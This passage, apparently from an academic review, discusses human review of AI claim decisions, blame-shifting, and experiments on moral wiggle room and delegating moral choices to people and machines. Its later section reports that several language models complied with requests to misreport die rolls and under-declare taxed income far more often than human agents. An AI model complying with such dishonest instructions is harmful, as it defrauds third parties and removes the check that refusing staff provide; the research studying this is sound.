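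Elish accepts that the pilots should have been able to recover the plane. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the pilots arguably had causal power, but their self-control and their grasp of what was happening failed. Both failures had a lot to do with how other people had designed the cockpit and the job, so the pilots were at most partly responsible and far from being *the* cause.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a concept, so we can't infer from them how often operators become crumple zones. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25 radiation machine, where the press blamed the computer. The operators could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the overdoses became public, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath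 of well-publicised accidents.

A crumple zone is the reverse of moral wiggle room for the employee, because she receives blame she doesn't deserve. But it can give her manager wiggle room, because once people have blamed her, they may never ask about the quota.

Guersenzvaig and Monett (2026), in *When Responsibility Enables Ethics Washing*, make a similar complaint about guidelines for using AI. They argue that institutions protect themselves by shifting most of the responsibility to end users, while still claiming to have acted responsibly because they recommended responsible use. They are writing for academics, and they offer an argument rather than measurements. But the insurer could easily shift responsibility in the same way, by adding a line to its staff handbook that tells reviewers to check every recommendation carefully, which nobody could do at 400 files a day.

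### When it pays to override

So far the employee has wanted to catch errors. Whether that lasts may depend on what happens to her when she overrides the system.

Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that the machine is wrong about a file. *F* is the blame she gets for following a wrong output, *O* is the blame for overriding a right one, and *c* is the effort of overriding. If she follows the machine, she can expect blame of *p* × *F*. If she overrides it, she can expect (1 − *p*) × *O*, and she also has to make the effort. If she cares only about her own blame and effort, she overrides only when

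*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *O* + *c*

which is the same as *p* > (*O* + *c*) / (*F* + *O*). The table gives the threshold for some invented values.

| Blame for following a wrong output (*F*) | Blame for overriding a right one (*O*) | Effort (*c*) | How sure she must be that the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | more than 84% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | more than 52.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | more than 60% |
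| 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | she never overrides |

In the first row, she approves a refusal even when she thinks it is probably wrong, unless she is more than 84% sure. She has a working override in these cases and good reason to use it, so the 72 seconds no longer excuse her. The formula predicts what a self-interested reviewer will do, but it doesn't show that she is entitled to do it. Fear for her job might reduce the blame, but I doubt the patient would think it removed the blame entirely. In the last row, the effort of overriding outweighs any blame she could face for following a wrong output, so she wouldn't override even if she were certain the output was wrong.

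Being 84% sure that a recommendation is wrong also takes strong evidence. If the employee knows that only 5% of recommendations are wrong, she needs to find something in the file that is about 100 times as likely to appear when the machine is wrong as when it is right. With equal blame, as in the second row, it needs to be 21 times as likely. A doctor's letter might be strong enough evidence, but most of what she can see in 72 seconds won't be.

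*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models why a reviewer might be blamed more for overriding an algorithm. In one example, an algorithm recommends keeping a defendant in jail. If the judge releases him and he commits a crime, she suffers an extra loss because she went against the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two sources for this loss. One is institutional, such as an audit or, for a doctor, a malpractice suit. The other is psychological, since people tend to feel losses from a reference point more keenly than gains, and the recommendation may provide that reference point.

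They also explain why the penalties for the two kinds of mistake may be unequal. If the judge jails a man who would have done no harm, nobody finds out, because nobody sees how he would have behaved if released. Similarly, the insurer may not notice when it wrongly denies a patient a scan, because she may give up, whereas an unnecessary payment shows up in its accounts.

The override formula fits into their model if we leave out effort, which their basic version does not include. Suppose the judge loses 1 for either kind of mistake, and loses 3 more if she goes against the recommendation and it turns out badly. Then *F* is 1 and *O* is 4, and she must be 80% sure the machine is wrong before she overrides it. Without the extra penalty, she would need to be only 50% sure. So blame accounts for 30 of the 34 percentage points between 50% and the employee's 84%, and effort accounts for the other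 four.

We can apply the same numbers to McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example. The judge and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above a half, and the judge sees only the recommendation. Without the penalty, she releases a quarter of the defendants whom the algorithm would jail and gets 12.5% of these cases wrong. With the penalty, she releases a tenth and gets 17% wrong. The penalty makes her ignore some of her own information, which was the reason for having a judge. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings she ignores so much that she would decide better without a recommendation.

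This theoretical result shows that lopsided blame is enough to make people follow a machine too often, but not that it explains any particular workplace. Automation bias could produce the same record of rare overrides. A reviewer with automation bias underestimates *p*, while one who fears blame may estimate *p* correctly and approve the recommendation anyway. Training might help the first reviewer, but the second needs her manager to treat her differently.

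Lowering *O* from 4 to 1 reduces the threshold from 84% to 60% without making the employee any more of a crumple zone. This seems clearly better to me than punishing her harder for following wrong outputs. Raising *F* from 1 to 4 would reduce the threshold further, to 52.5%, but she would then get four times the blame for each of her 15 daily errors, most of which she had no real chance to catch.

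Smaller changes can matter too. Sterz and colleagues point out that if reviewers have to file a report after every override, they may let wrong outputs stand because they doubt they could justify changing them. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes answer "don't know". The reviewer then has no recommendation to override, so she can use her own information without worrying about how to justify an override. In all these cases, somebody other than the reviewer decides how the review is set up. Even her intentions, which seem to be the one condition she controls, depend partly on her employer.

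### Taking responsibility by declaring it

Perhaps the insurer could settle the matter by contract, having the employee sign a statement on her first day that she takes responsibility for every decision she approves. The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens have proposed something similar for autonomous weapons. A commander would accept blame in advance for whatever the weapons do, as a condition of her rank, somewhat as a patient accepts the risks of an operation by consenting to it.

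Kiener (2025) thinks that taking responsibility could be a *normative power*, meaning that people can give themselves a moral duty just by communicating that they are doing so, as when they make a promise. But on his view, they can take on only the duty to answer for a harm, not blame for it. The commander's signature doesn't make her blameworthy, because blaming her is inappropriate if she did nothing wrong, and if she did do wrong, she was already to blame.

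This objection seems decisive to me, and it also applies to the insurer's contract. Legal penalties sometimes apply without fault, but they are unfair to someone who signs in advance, because she can't foresee what she will be punished for. If she may instead decide case by case whether to accept the penalty, she can decline, and then there is again nobody to punish.

A duty to answer is easier to defend. People who suffer harm often want someone to *owe* them an explanation, and a person can volunteer to take on that duty, even after the event. Kiener limits this power to people who had some part in developing or using the system, since an apology from a stranger would be meaningless or even insulting. He also thinks an employer could make this duty a condition of certain jobs.

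I'm less comfortable with that last step where the reviewer has little choice about signing. Philosophers can distinguish answering for a harm from being to blame for it, but a patient or a journalist who hears "I take responsibility" may well take it as a confession. The employee can also say little beyond "I had 72 seconds and I saw one line". It would be better if the manager made the declaration, since he is the one who can explain the quota.

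### Responsibility on paper

Critics of human review argue more broadly that institutions *impute* responsibility, treating a person as responsible even though the preconditions are absent. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI, describes two ways this can happen. In *nominal responsibility*, someone is responsible on paper but has no actual authority to intervene. In *synchronic overload*, the system is too fast, complex or large for people to oversee as it runs.

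The employee with 400 files is overloaded. If managers routinely reverse a colleague's overrides, that colleague has only nominal responsibility. More time would help the employee but not the colleague, who needs authority. An insurer that tries to improve its reviewers' working conditions may therefore choose a remedy that doesn't address their actual problem.

The charge of imputation is correct about blame, for the same reason that signing a statement can't make anyone blameworthy. But institutions also assign duties, and they can reasonably assign a duty before the means to carry it out exist. If the employee must sign every refusal but may decline to sign until she has had time to read the file, her signature gives her some power over the quota, because the insurer would have to slow down or hire more people. If she can't decline, her signature mainly gives the insurer someone to name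 when something goes wrong.

*Don't blame me* (2026) also raises the question of whether to require human oversight at all when a system's design undermines the reviewer's responsibility and her involvement adds little. For the employee with 400 files, the answer depends partly on the five errors she catches. Those five patients are better off because she is there, even if she is a poor choice to blame for the fifteen errors she misses.

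## Experiments on how people excuse selfish choices

A reviewer who approves a refusal without opening the patient's file may be short of time or afraid of being blamed for overriding it. She may also prefer not to know what is in the file. Economists have studied this last motive in games between people, with a few dollars at stake and no AI involved.

### What a single click changed

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang started with a dictator game with two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and an anonymous receiver $1. Option B paid each of them $5. Most dictators gave up $1 to give the receiver $4 more, and only 26% chose A.

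In the hidden-payoff version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but a coin toss had determined whether the receiver's payoffs stayed as before or were swapped. If they were swapped, A paid the receiver $5 and B paid $1, so A was better for both players. The dictator could click a button to find out which case applied, and doing so was free. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44% of the dictators did not click, and that 86% of these chose A. Among all dictators whose interests conflicted with the receiver's, 63% chose A, compared with 26% when the payoffs were visible.

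A dictator who chooses A without clicking does the receiver no harm on average, because the receiver can expect $3 from either option, the average of $1 and $5. The failure to click is what needs explaining. A dictator who would gladly give up $1 so that somebody else gains $4 should click, because half the time she will find a chance to do that. Spiekermann concludes that dictators can't simply have preferences about how the money ends up, since people with such preferences would always click.

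Another version of the experiment left the consequences known but split the decision between two dictators, and the receiver did badly only if both chose selfishly. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, compares this to two friends who get chocolate ice cream only if both ask for it, and vanilla otherwise. If both prefer vanilla, the rule gives them no reason to ask for chocolate. Likewise, a dictator who wanted the fair outcome could still guarantee it alone. The second dictator added only the thought that someone else helped cause the result, and perhaps some loyalty to that person, who also gained from the selfish outcome.

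In the last version, a computer picked one of the options at random if the dictator took too long. A receiver who ended up with $1 could not be sure whether the dictator or the computer had chosen it, and a dictator who hesitated might never have to choose. Dana, Weber and Kuang found that dictators were significantly less generous in these versions than in the baseline. They concluded that many of the generous dictators in the baseline had acted fairly mainly because they disliked *appearing* unfair, to themselves or to others.

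### Excuse or oversight?

Dictators may leave the button alone for reasons other than excusing a selfish choice. Clicking it takes a little effort and delays their payment, and people often leave things as they find them. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these explanations by having each dictator open one of two paper folders, only one of which revealed the receiver's payoffs. Opening either folder took the same time and effort. The experiment was also double-blind, so even the experimenters could not learn who had chosen what. Of the dictators, 53% still opened the folder that did not show the receiver's payoffs.

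| Share choosing selfishly when interests conflict | Dana, Weber and Kuang | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in plain view | 26% | 22% |
| Payoffs hidden, all dictators | 63% | 78% |
| Payoffs hidden, dictators who looked | 25% | 60% |
| Payoffs hidden, dictators who did not look | 100% | 100% |

The two experiments had similar results, but both were very small. The percentages are consistent with 16 dictators in the original hidden-payoff game with conflicting interests and nine in the replication. Larson and Capra report a probability of 0.028 that a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance. With nine dictators in each condition, that figure matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives 0.057, so the replication is only suggestive on its own.

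The folder design also doesn't show how much the default matters. It made neither knowledge nor ignorance the default, whereas in ordinary life one of them usually is. Larson and Capra thought it reasonable to expect more generosity if the payoffs appeared automatically and hiding them took a click, but they did not test this.

Some dictators in the original experiment may have been confused. When the receiver's payoffs were swapped, A was better for both players, yet one in ten of the dictators who had looked at them chose B. But nobody did so in the replication, and a few confused dictators could not account for a rise in selfish choices from 26% to 63%.

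Others may not care about the receiver and so have no reason to click the button. The baseline gives a rough estimate of their share, because 26% chose selfishly there with all the information visible. Since 44% did not click, indifference leaves at least 18 percentage points unexplained.

Inattention is harder to rule out. Among the original dictators who looked, 25% chose selfishly, against 26% in the baseline, as one would expect if a random half had failed to notice the button or bother with it. The 25% is probably only two people out of eight, so this isn't strong evidence. But people also leave plenty of harmless information unread, so inattention probably explains at least some of the cases here.

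*Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013) provides better evidence that inattention doesn't fully explain why people stay ignorant. In two experiments modelled on the hidden-payoff game, many people looked at the other player's payoffs only after making their decision. They were evidently curious enough to look once the answer could no longer affect their choice. Some people were even willing to pay to stay ignorant, so they must have noticed that the information was available.

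*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, provides the largest body of evidence. It pools experiments covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Vu and colleagues found that about 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. The rate of avoidance in the original experiment was therefore typical, but generosity fell by 37 points, more than twice the average.

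These two averages allow a rough estimate of how many people use ignorance as an excuse. If the people who looked behaved as they would have with the payoffs in plain view, and those who didn't look chose selfishly, then the whole 15.6-point difference comes from the 40% who avoided the information. About 39% of that group would then have been generous if they had known the payoffs, so ignorance served as their excuse. The other 61% would have been selfish anyway.

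### Protecting a self-image

An example with invented numbers shows why someone might pay not to know how their choice affects another person. A dictator cares nothing for the receiver but dislikes thinking of herself as selfish. Taking the extra dollar would feel as bad to her as losing $1.50 if she knew what it cost the receiver, but only as bad as losing 30 cents if she hadn't looked.

When the payoffs are visible, A is worth $4.50 to her and B is worth $5, so she chooses B and appears generous. When they are hidden, choosing A without looking is worth $5.70 to her. Looking is worth $5.50 on average, because half the time she finds no conflict and takes $6, and half the time she has to be fair and takes $5. She therefore prefers not to look, and would pay up to 20 cents to avoid it.

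Another dictator might value each dollar the receiver gets at 30 cents of her own. Giving the receiver $4 more is worth $1.20 to her and costs her $1, so she too chooses B when she can see the payoffs. When the payoffs are hidden, she gains an average of 10 cents by looking, so she would pay to see them. The two dictators make the same choice in the baseline, but they can be told apart in the hidden-payoff game.

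The example assumes that people feel less guilty when they don't know the effects of their choice. Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, offer a model of why this might be so, in which people learn what kind of person they are partly from their own actions, much as an outsider would. Knowingly taking $4 from somebody to gain $1 is clear evidence of selfishness. Choosing not to find out what the other person would lose is weaker evidence, so a person can go on believing that she would have done the right thing if she had known.

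People can also protect their self-image by adjusting their idea of fairness. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Konow in which pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes but earned arbitrarily different rates, always higher for the "dictator", who then divided the joint earnings. Dictators kept 59% on average. Konow then asked them to divide money between two strangers whose rates matched their own and their partner's. They had nothing to gain from this decision but still tended to favour the stranger with the higher rate, whereas people who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally. The dictators seem to have convinced themselves that a rule that suited them was fair, though Spiekermann allows that they may just have identified with the stranger in their own position.

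If this is how it works, a reviewer who skips the file may well be sincere when she says afterwards that she would have approved the scan if she had seen the letter.

### Reputation, weak preferences and the rules people think apply

A concern for reputation predicts much of the same behaviour, since other people can also mistake ignorance for innocence. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators with $10 to divide take $9 and leave the game without the receiver learning about it or getting anything. About a third were willing to leave. Neither greed nor concern for the receiver easily explains this, because dictators who stayed could have kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the receiver $1. Leaving makes more sense for someone who wants to avoid disappointing a receiver who knows about the game.

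In a newspaper experiment by Ockenfels and Werner, which Spiekermann also describes, 701 members of the public said how they would divide either €1,000 or €3,000 with a receiver. Of those with €3,000, 2.6% offered exactly €500 when the receiver would learn which sum had been available, and 7.6% did when the receiver would not. The people who offered €500 out of €3,000 were probably hoping to look as if they were sharing €1,000 equally. They knew the truth about their own offer, so self-image does little to explain the difference between the two conditions. But that difference is only five percentage points, which suggests that few people bother with this deception.

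Reputation can't easily explain Larson and Capra's result, on the other hand, because nobody could connect a dictator with a choice. They suggest that reputation may still have affected the dictators who looked and then chose selfishly. The receivers could not tell whether their dictator had looked, so even an informed dictator could hope that a receiver would blame a bad outcome on ignorance.

A third explanation is that people care about fairness, but so weakly that they need a push to act on it. Seeing the receiver's $1 payoff on the screen provides that push, which is missing when the payoff is hidden behind a button. This fits the people who don't bother to click, and it implies that it matters whether the payoffs are shown by default. It doesn't fit the people who pay to stay ignorant, because even a weak preference for fairness gives no reason to spend money on avoiding the facts.

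In *Objective and Subjective Compliance*, Spiekermann and Weiss suggest a more charitable explanation based on norms. Some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. They would be following a less demanding version of fairness rather than pretending to care about it. Spiekermann thinks people have an obligation to find out morally important facts when doing so is easy. If he is right, these people are mistaken about what fairness requires, but caring more about being fair would not correct their mistake.

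These explanations call for different remedies. Recording which files a reviewer opens would influence someone protecting her reputation. Opening every file automatically would help someone who wouldn't otherwise get around to it. A person who sincerely thinks the one-line reason is enough could be told that it isn't. Someone protecting her self-image is harder to deal with, because she may find another excuse when one is removed.

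### Getting somebody else to do it

Delegation offers a more elaborate excuse, because the delegator can gain from a selfish act without carrying it out. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), players repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, often close to nothing.

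The repeated rounds probably matter, because a player who dislikes how much an agent gave away can hire a different one in the next round. Agents who want the work therefore have a reason to give less, without anyone asking them to be selfish. Players can then say that the agent chose the amount, and agents can say that the job required it.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether delegating a choice changes whom other people hold responsible for it. Players could choose a fair division, choose an unfair one or leave the choice to someone else, and other participants could then punish them. The researchers used the punishment to measure how responsible people held each player. They found that delegating did shift responsibility onto the person who made the final choice, and that the prospect of shifting it could be a strong motive for delegating.

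Shifting some blame to the delegate is reasonable, since the delegate could have chosen fairly. One simple way to judge how much is to compare how much each person's choice raised the chance of the unfair outcome. If delegates chose unfairly 40% of the time, to take an invented figure, delegating would raise that chance from zero to 40%, and a delegate's unfair choice would raise it from 40% to 100%. By this measure, the delegator bears 40% of the responsibility. If delegates almost always choose unfairly, as many of the agents in Hamman and colleagues' experiments seem to have done, the delegator bears nearly all of it. People who punish only the last person to act are therefore most mistaken when the delegator knew exactly what would happen.

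Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found that people punished a selfish choice less when the transaction passed through an intermediary, even a completely passive one. In the experiment, a player could keep money from a poorer player, and a third party could punish the player for doing so. The third party punished less when there was an intermediary, even though the poorest player ended up with less money, because the player who kept the money was one step further from the outcome.

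Each participant in Coffman's experiment played all four roles over four rounds, so the punishers had been, or would soon be, in the culprit's position. That could have made them more lenient in general, but it does not explain why they were more lenient when there was an intermediary.

Bartling and Fischbacher's delegates could have refused to act unfairly, which gave people some reason to blame them. Coffman's passive intermediaries had no such choice, so the reduction in punishment did not reflect anything they had done. In the terms used for the insurer, somebody escaped blame they deserved even though nobody else had earned it.

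### What a review arrangement could reproduce

The insurer's review step is structured much like several of these games. The link to the patient's file resembles the button that revealed the receiver's payoffs. Like each of the two dictators, the employee can prevent the harm by herself but never causes it by herself. If the insurer moved her to an on-the-loop role, the patient could not tell whether a person had decided anything. The same was true in the timer version, although the insurer's system does not choose at random.

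The incentives are less similar. A dictator keeps the extra dollar, while the employee who refuses a claim gains only a few minutes and perhaps her manager's approval. The manager has more to gain, because refusals save the insurer money. The experiments would therefore better fit a manager who avoided information, by not ordering an audit of wrongful refusals or by not reading the report. He could also act like the players in Hamman and colleagues' experiments, by keeping the reviewers who rarely override the AI and never telling anyone to refuse a claim.

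If a passive intermediary is enough to reduce punishment, as Coffman's result suggests, a reviewer whose overrides never take effect could still protect the insurer from blame. The patient would get no benefit from the review and would find it harder to hold anyone accountable for the refusal.

There are good reasons why this prediction might fail. The games were short, the sums were small, and the other party was a person. People may not treat a machine that makes recommendations as a fellow decision-maker, and a professional reviewer may feel a duty to patients that a student does not feel towards an anonymous receiver.

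Researchers could test this with invented claims, which would put no patients at risk. One group of reviewers would be allowed to open the file only before deciding and another only afterwards, with the same time set aside for reading. If far more reviewers read the file after deciding, when it can no longer oblige them to do anything, reviewers are probably avoiding information they would have to act on. If hardly anyone reads it at either point, boredom or indifference is the likelier explanation. If nearly everyone reads it beforehand when given the time, the problem at the insurer is that 72 seconds is too short.

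## Experiments on handing moral decisions to machines

A selfish player in a dictator game might get little relief from sharing the decision with a computer, because the computer feels no guilt and can't be punished. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) tested this with 399 people in Jena, most of them students.

### Sharing a choice with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel used the payoffs from Dana, Weber and Kuang's game. Some dictators decided alone and others in pairs, as in that experiment's two-dictator version. In another version, a computer made one of the two choices, and the person it replaced made no decision but still received the money. The computer chose selfishly as often as human players had in an earlier session, and the participants knew this.

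The dictators then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible they would feel for an unfair outcome. Kirchkamp and Strobel expected dictators to feel more responsible with a computer partner than with a human one, but found no clear difference. Dictators with a computer partner felt 2 points less responsible, with a confidence interval from 9 points less to 4 points more. Feelings of guilt also hardly differed between the two groups.

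The computer still had an effect. Dictators with a partner felt less responsible than dictators who decided alone, by 14 points if the partner was human and about 16 points if it was a computer. Dictators with a computer partner also held it 15 points less responsible than other dictators held their human partners. Some of the perceived responsibility therefore disappeared, because these dictators felt less of it without assigning more to the computer. This isn't evidence of a real responsibility gap, since every dictator could have guaranteed the fair outcome alone.

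The effect on behaviour is less clear. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, selfish choices were rarest among dictators who decided alone, more common with a computer partner and most common with a human one, but none of these differences was significant. With about 61 deciding dictators in each version, only a difference of roughly 18 percentage points or more would have been significant. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's smaller experiment, 65% chose selfishly in pairs and 26% alone. Kirchkamp and Strobel would very probably have detected a gap that large, so sharing a decision probably matters less than the earlier result suggested.

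The finding on responsibility is also less settled than it looks. Strobel and Kirchkamp's earlier conference paper, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2017), reported that having a machine partner strongly affected how responsible people felt. In the 2018 version, such an effect appears only in dictators' ratings of their responsibility for the other player's earnings. They felt 19 points more responsible for those earnings when a computer had taken over that player's choice. This is reasonable, because that player could no longer affect the earnings.

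### Setting a goal instead of giving an order

Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictators knew how the computer would behave, so they had little ambiguity to exploit. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues varied how vague people could be when they told a machine what to do. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for every dot reported. Reporting these rolls honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting all sixes earned 60.

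In an experiment with 597 people, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four ways of reporting:

- *Reporting the rolls themselves.* About 95% were honest.
- *Writing rules for a machine.* Participants specified what the machine should report for each face of the die. About 75% wrote honest rules.
- *Choosing training data.* Participants picked one of three sets of examples. The reports in one set matched the rolls, those in another were sometimes too high, and those in the remaining set were always six. About 50% picked the honest set.
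- *Setting a goal.* Participants turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 15% chose full accuracy.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that the figures for training data and goals are low because people don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit only asks for more money and can let the machine work out how to get it, whereas writing that a two should become a six means writing down a lie.

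The finding that only 15% of people were honest probably exaggerates how many wanted to lie. Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so people who turned the dial at random would have looked honest 14% of the time. People who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as partial cheats, although that notch was worth only about four cents if the settings were evenly spaced. Köbis and colleagues also compared the number of dots reported, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held. The dial does seem to increase cheating, but the result doesn't mean that 85% of people would lie outright if they had one.

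People may also have treated the profit setting as permission to cheat, since the researchers had put it on the dial. The researchers did not present lying as an option to people who reported for themselves. This explanation would weaken the claim that people were looking for an excuse, but the same thing could happen at work if a manager assumes that every setting a software company supplies is acceptable.

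The drop from 95% to 75% is harder to explain, and Köbis and colleagues had not expected it. A person who writes rules has to state the lie in full, so vagueness can't be the reason. Perhaps a person writing a rule has to act dishonestly only once, before seeing any roll, while a person reporting for herself has to look at a two and call it a six.

Another experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method they had. If people were seeking an excuse, more of them should have delegated when they could use the training data or the dial. Those who delegated were about as honest as in the first experiment. It seems that people often used a vague way to cheat when they had one, but did not go out of their way to get one. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment,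 but found no clear pattern in the answers, so their explanation is an inference from what people did.

### Asking in plain words

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, and their instructions can be as vague as a dial or as precise as a rule. Such instructions also allow a fair comparison between machines and people, because a delegator can give the same ones to either. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot, and report die rolls themselves.

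About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account. That is close to the rate for written rules and far below the rate for the dial. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. However, each participant wrote instructions for both, and some may have wanted to be consistent, which would hide a small difference.

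A tax task did show a small difference between human and machine agents. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. People instructing a human agent intended it to declare 85.0% of their income on average, and people instructing a machine intended 82.9%. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would matter to a tax authority. But the difference between writing rules and turning a dial was much larger, so how people gave instructions mattered much more than whether the agent was human.

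The human and machine agents differed much more. When a delegator asked for full cheating on the die rolls, human agents complied about 40% of the time, even though they earned more by complying, while the machines complied about 95% of the time. When asked for full cheating in the tax task, humans complied about 25% of the time and the machine about 60%. Humans declared all the income in 35% of these cases, the same share as the machine. In another 39% they complied partly by declaring some of the income, which the machine rarely did.

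The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models in the die-roll task. Only one message, an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls added to the end of the user's instruction, got all four to report honestly more often than not. These models are now several generations old, so their compliance rates are not a guide to current systems.

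The findings on human agents have not become outdated in the same way. If a manager asks his staff to deny valid claims, some will refuse or do only part of what he asks. Replacing them with a machine that follows the instruction removes that check, even if he asks the machine only for things he would have asked of his staff.

Delegators can also get what they want without giving instructions. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This resembles the hiring in Hamman and colleagues' experiments, where players could drop an agent who gave away too much money. An insurer could similarly compare several claims systems and buy the one that refuses the most claims.

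Still, in both the die-roll and the tax studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, after having tried all the options. Most of those who had cheated also said this.

### Giving a donation choice to an AI

Some moral decisions are hard because nobody knows the right answer, and a person may want to hand them over even without gaining anything. They differ from cheating on a die roll, which is plainly wrong and earns the cheat money. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied this kind of delegation in two experiments with about 5,640 people.

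Participants could let a $5 donation go to a charity that would buy a mosquito net for one child, or switch to a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten. Instead of choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to another participant, and the other half could delegate it to an AI. The researchers told them almost nothing about the person or the AI. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money.

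In both experiments, most people kept the decision, but a larger share delegated it to the AI than to a person. In the first, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, which used larger samples chosen to represent the American and German populations, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Gogoll and Uhl, by contrast, had found that most people preferred delegating to a person rather than a computer when a decision affected somebody else.

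Hüholt and Szech think that delegating to AI is a way to shift responsibility, but at first sight the reasons participants gave in the first experiment suggest otherwise. Only 19% of those who delegated to the AI mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person. The most common reason for choosing the AI, given by 44%, was that it would make a better decision, while only 4% said that about a human delegate.

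Because so few people delegated to a person, these percentages hide how similar the numbers are. With 400 participants in each group, they work out as follows:

| | Could delegate to a person | Could delegate to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated | 27 | 68 |
| Said they wanted to hand over responsibility | 12 | 13 |
| Said the delegate would decide better | 1 | 30 |

Almost the same number of people in both groups said they wanted to get rid of responsibility. The belief that the AI would decide better can account for 29 of the 41 additional people who delegated to it. This leaves open whether they believed this beforehand or came to believe it because they wanted to delegate.

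### Believing what is convenient

The second experiment addresses this question by making the decision hypothetical for half of the participants, who read about the same charities but knew that no donation would follow. People who want to escape responsibility have less reason to delegate a hypothetical decision, so they should delegate more often when the donation is real.

More people delegated to the AI when the decision was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%). Delegation to another person fell from 20.7% when the decision was hypothetical to 15.9% when it was real. Hüholt and Szech had not predicted that fall. They suggest that people may feel a duty to decide for themselves if the alternative is another person who is no better qualified. Real consequences widened the gap between the two delegation rates by 8.6 percentage points, and more than half of this came from the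 fall in delegation to people.

The real and hypothetical decisions also differed in the effort they required. Participants who kept a real decision had to choose a charity within 20 seconds, while those who kept a hypothetical one never had to say which they preferred. Delegating a real decision therefore spared people some effort as well as responsibility. Effort can't explain why real consequences made people delegate less to a human, but it may have contributed to the small rise in delegation to the AI.

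Hüholt and Szech also asked all participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how well an AI can make moral decisions. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Participants were assigned to these decisions at random, so the higher rating is probably an effect of facing a real choice with an AI available. A sincere opinion about AI should not depend on whether a donation is real, so this is the study's best evidence that people adjust their beliefs to make delegation easier to justify.

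The shift is small. A randomly chosen person from the real group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the hypothetical group about 55% of the time. Even 2.81 is below the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant still leaned towards doubting the AI's moral ability.

It is also unclear whose beliefs changed. The averages include the 70% of people who kept the real decision and had no delegation to justify. If only the delegators had changed their minds, they would have needed to raise their ratings by about 0.6 points to produce the whole difference. Hüholt and Szech did not separate delegators from the others in their main test, because people who already trust AI are more likely to delegate to it. A more innocent explanation is that people thought harder about what an AI can do when they might actually use one, and so came to think somewhat better of it.

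The AI was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had decided for themselves. But a participant might reasonably have supposed that it had more information than she did about mosquito nets and vitamin A, so trusting it was not obviously foolish either.

Delegating was not selfish either, since delegators earned no extra money and both charities were among the most effective that an independent evaluator had found. Delegators could gain only relief from a difficult choice, and people who found the choice very difficult were more than twice as likely to delegate as those who found it very easy. Their choice is closer to the tragic choices that Danaher would like machines to take over than to that of a dictator who avoids finding out what her extra dollar costs somebody else. Delegators reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI, but people who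 feel less responsible to begin with may also be more willing to delegate.

### Paying to involve ChatGPT

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), delegators again had their own money at stake. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. If they did, ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for the payment. About 35% involved ChatGPT, even though doing so made the experiment take much longer.

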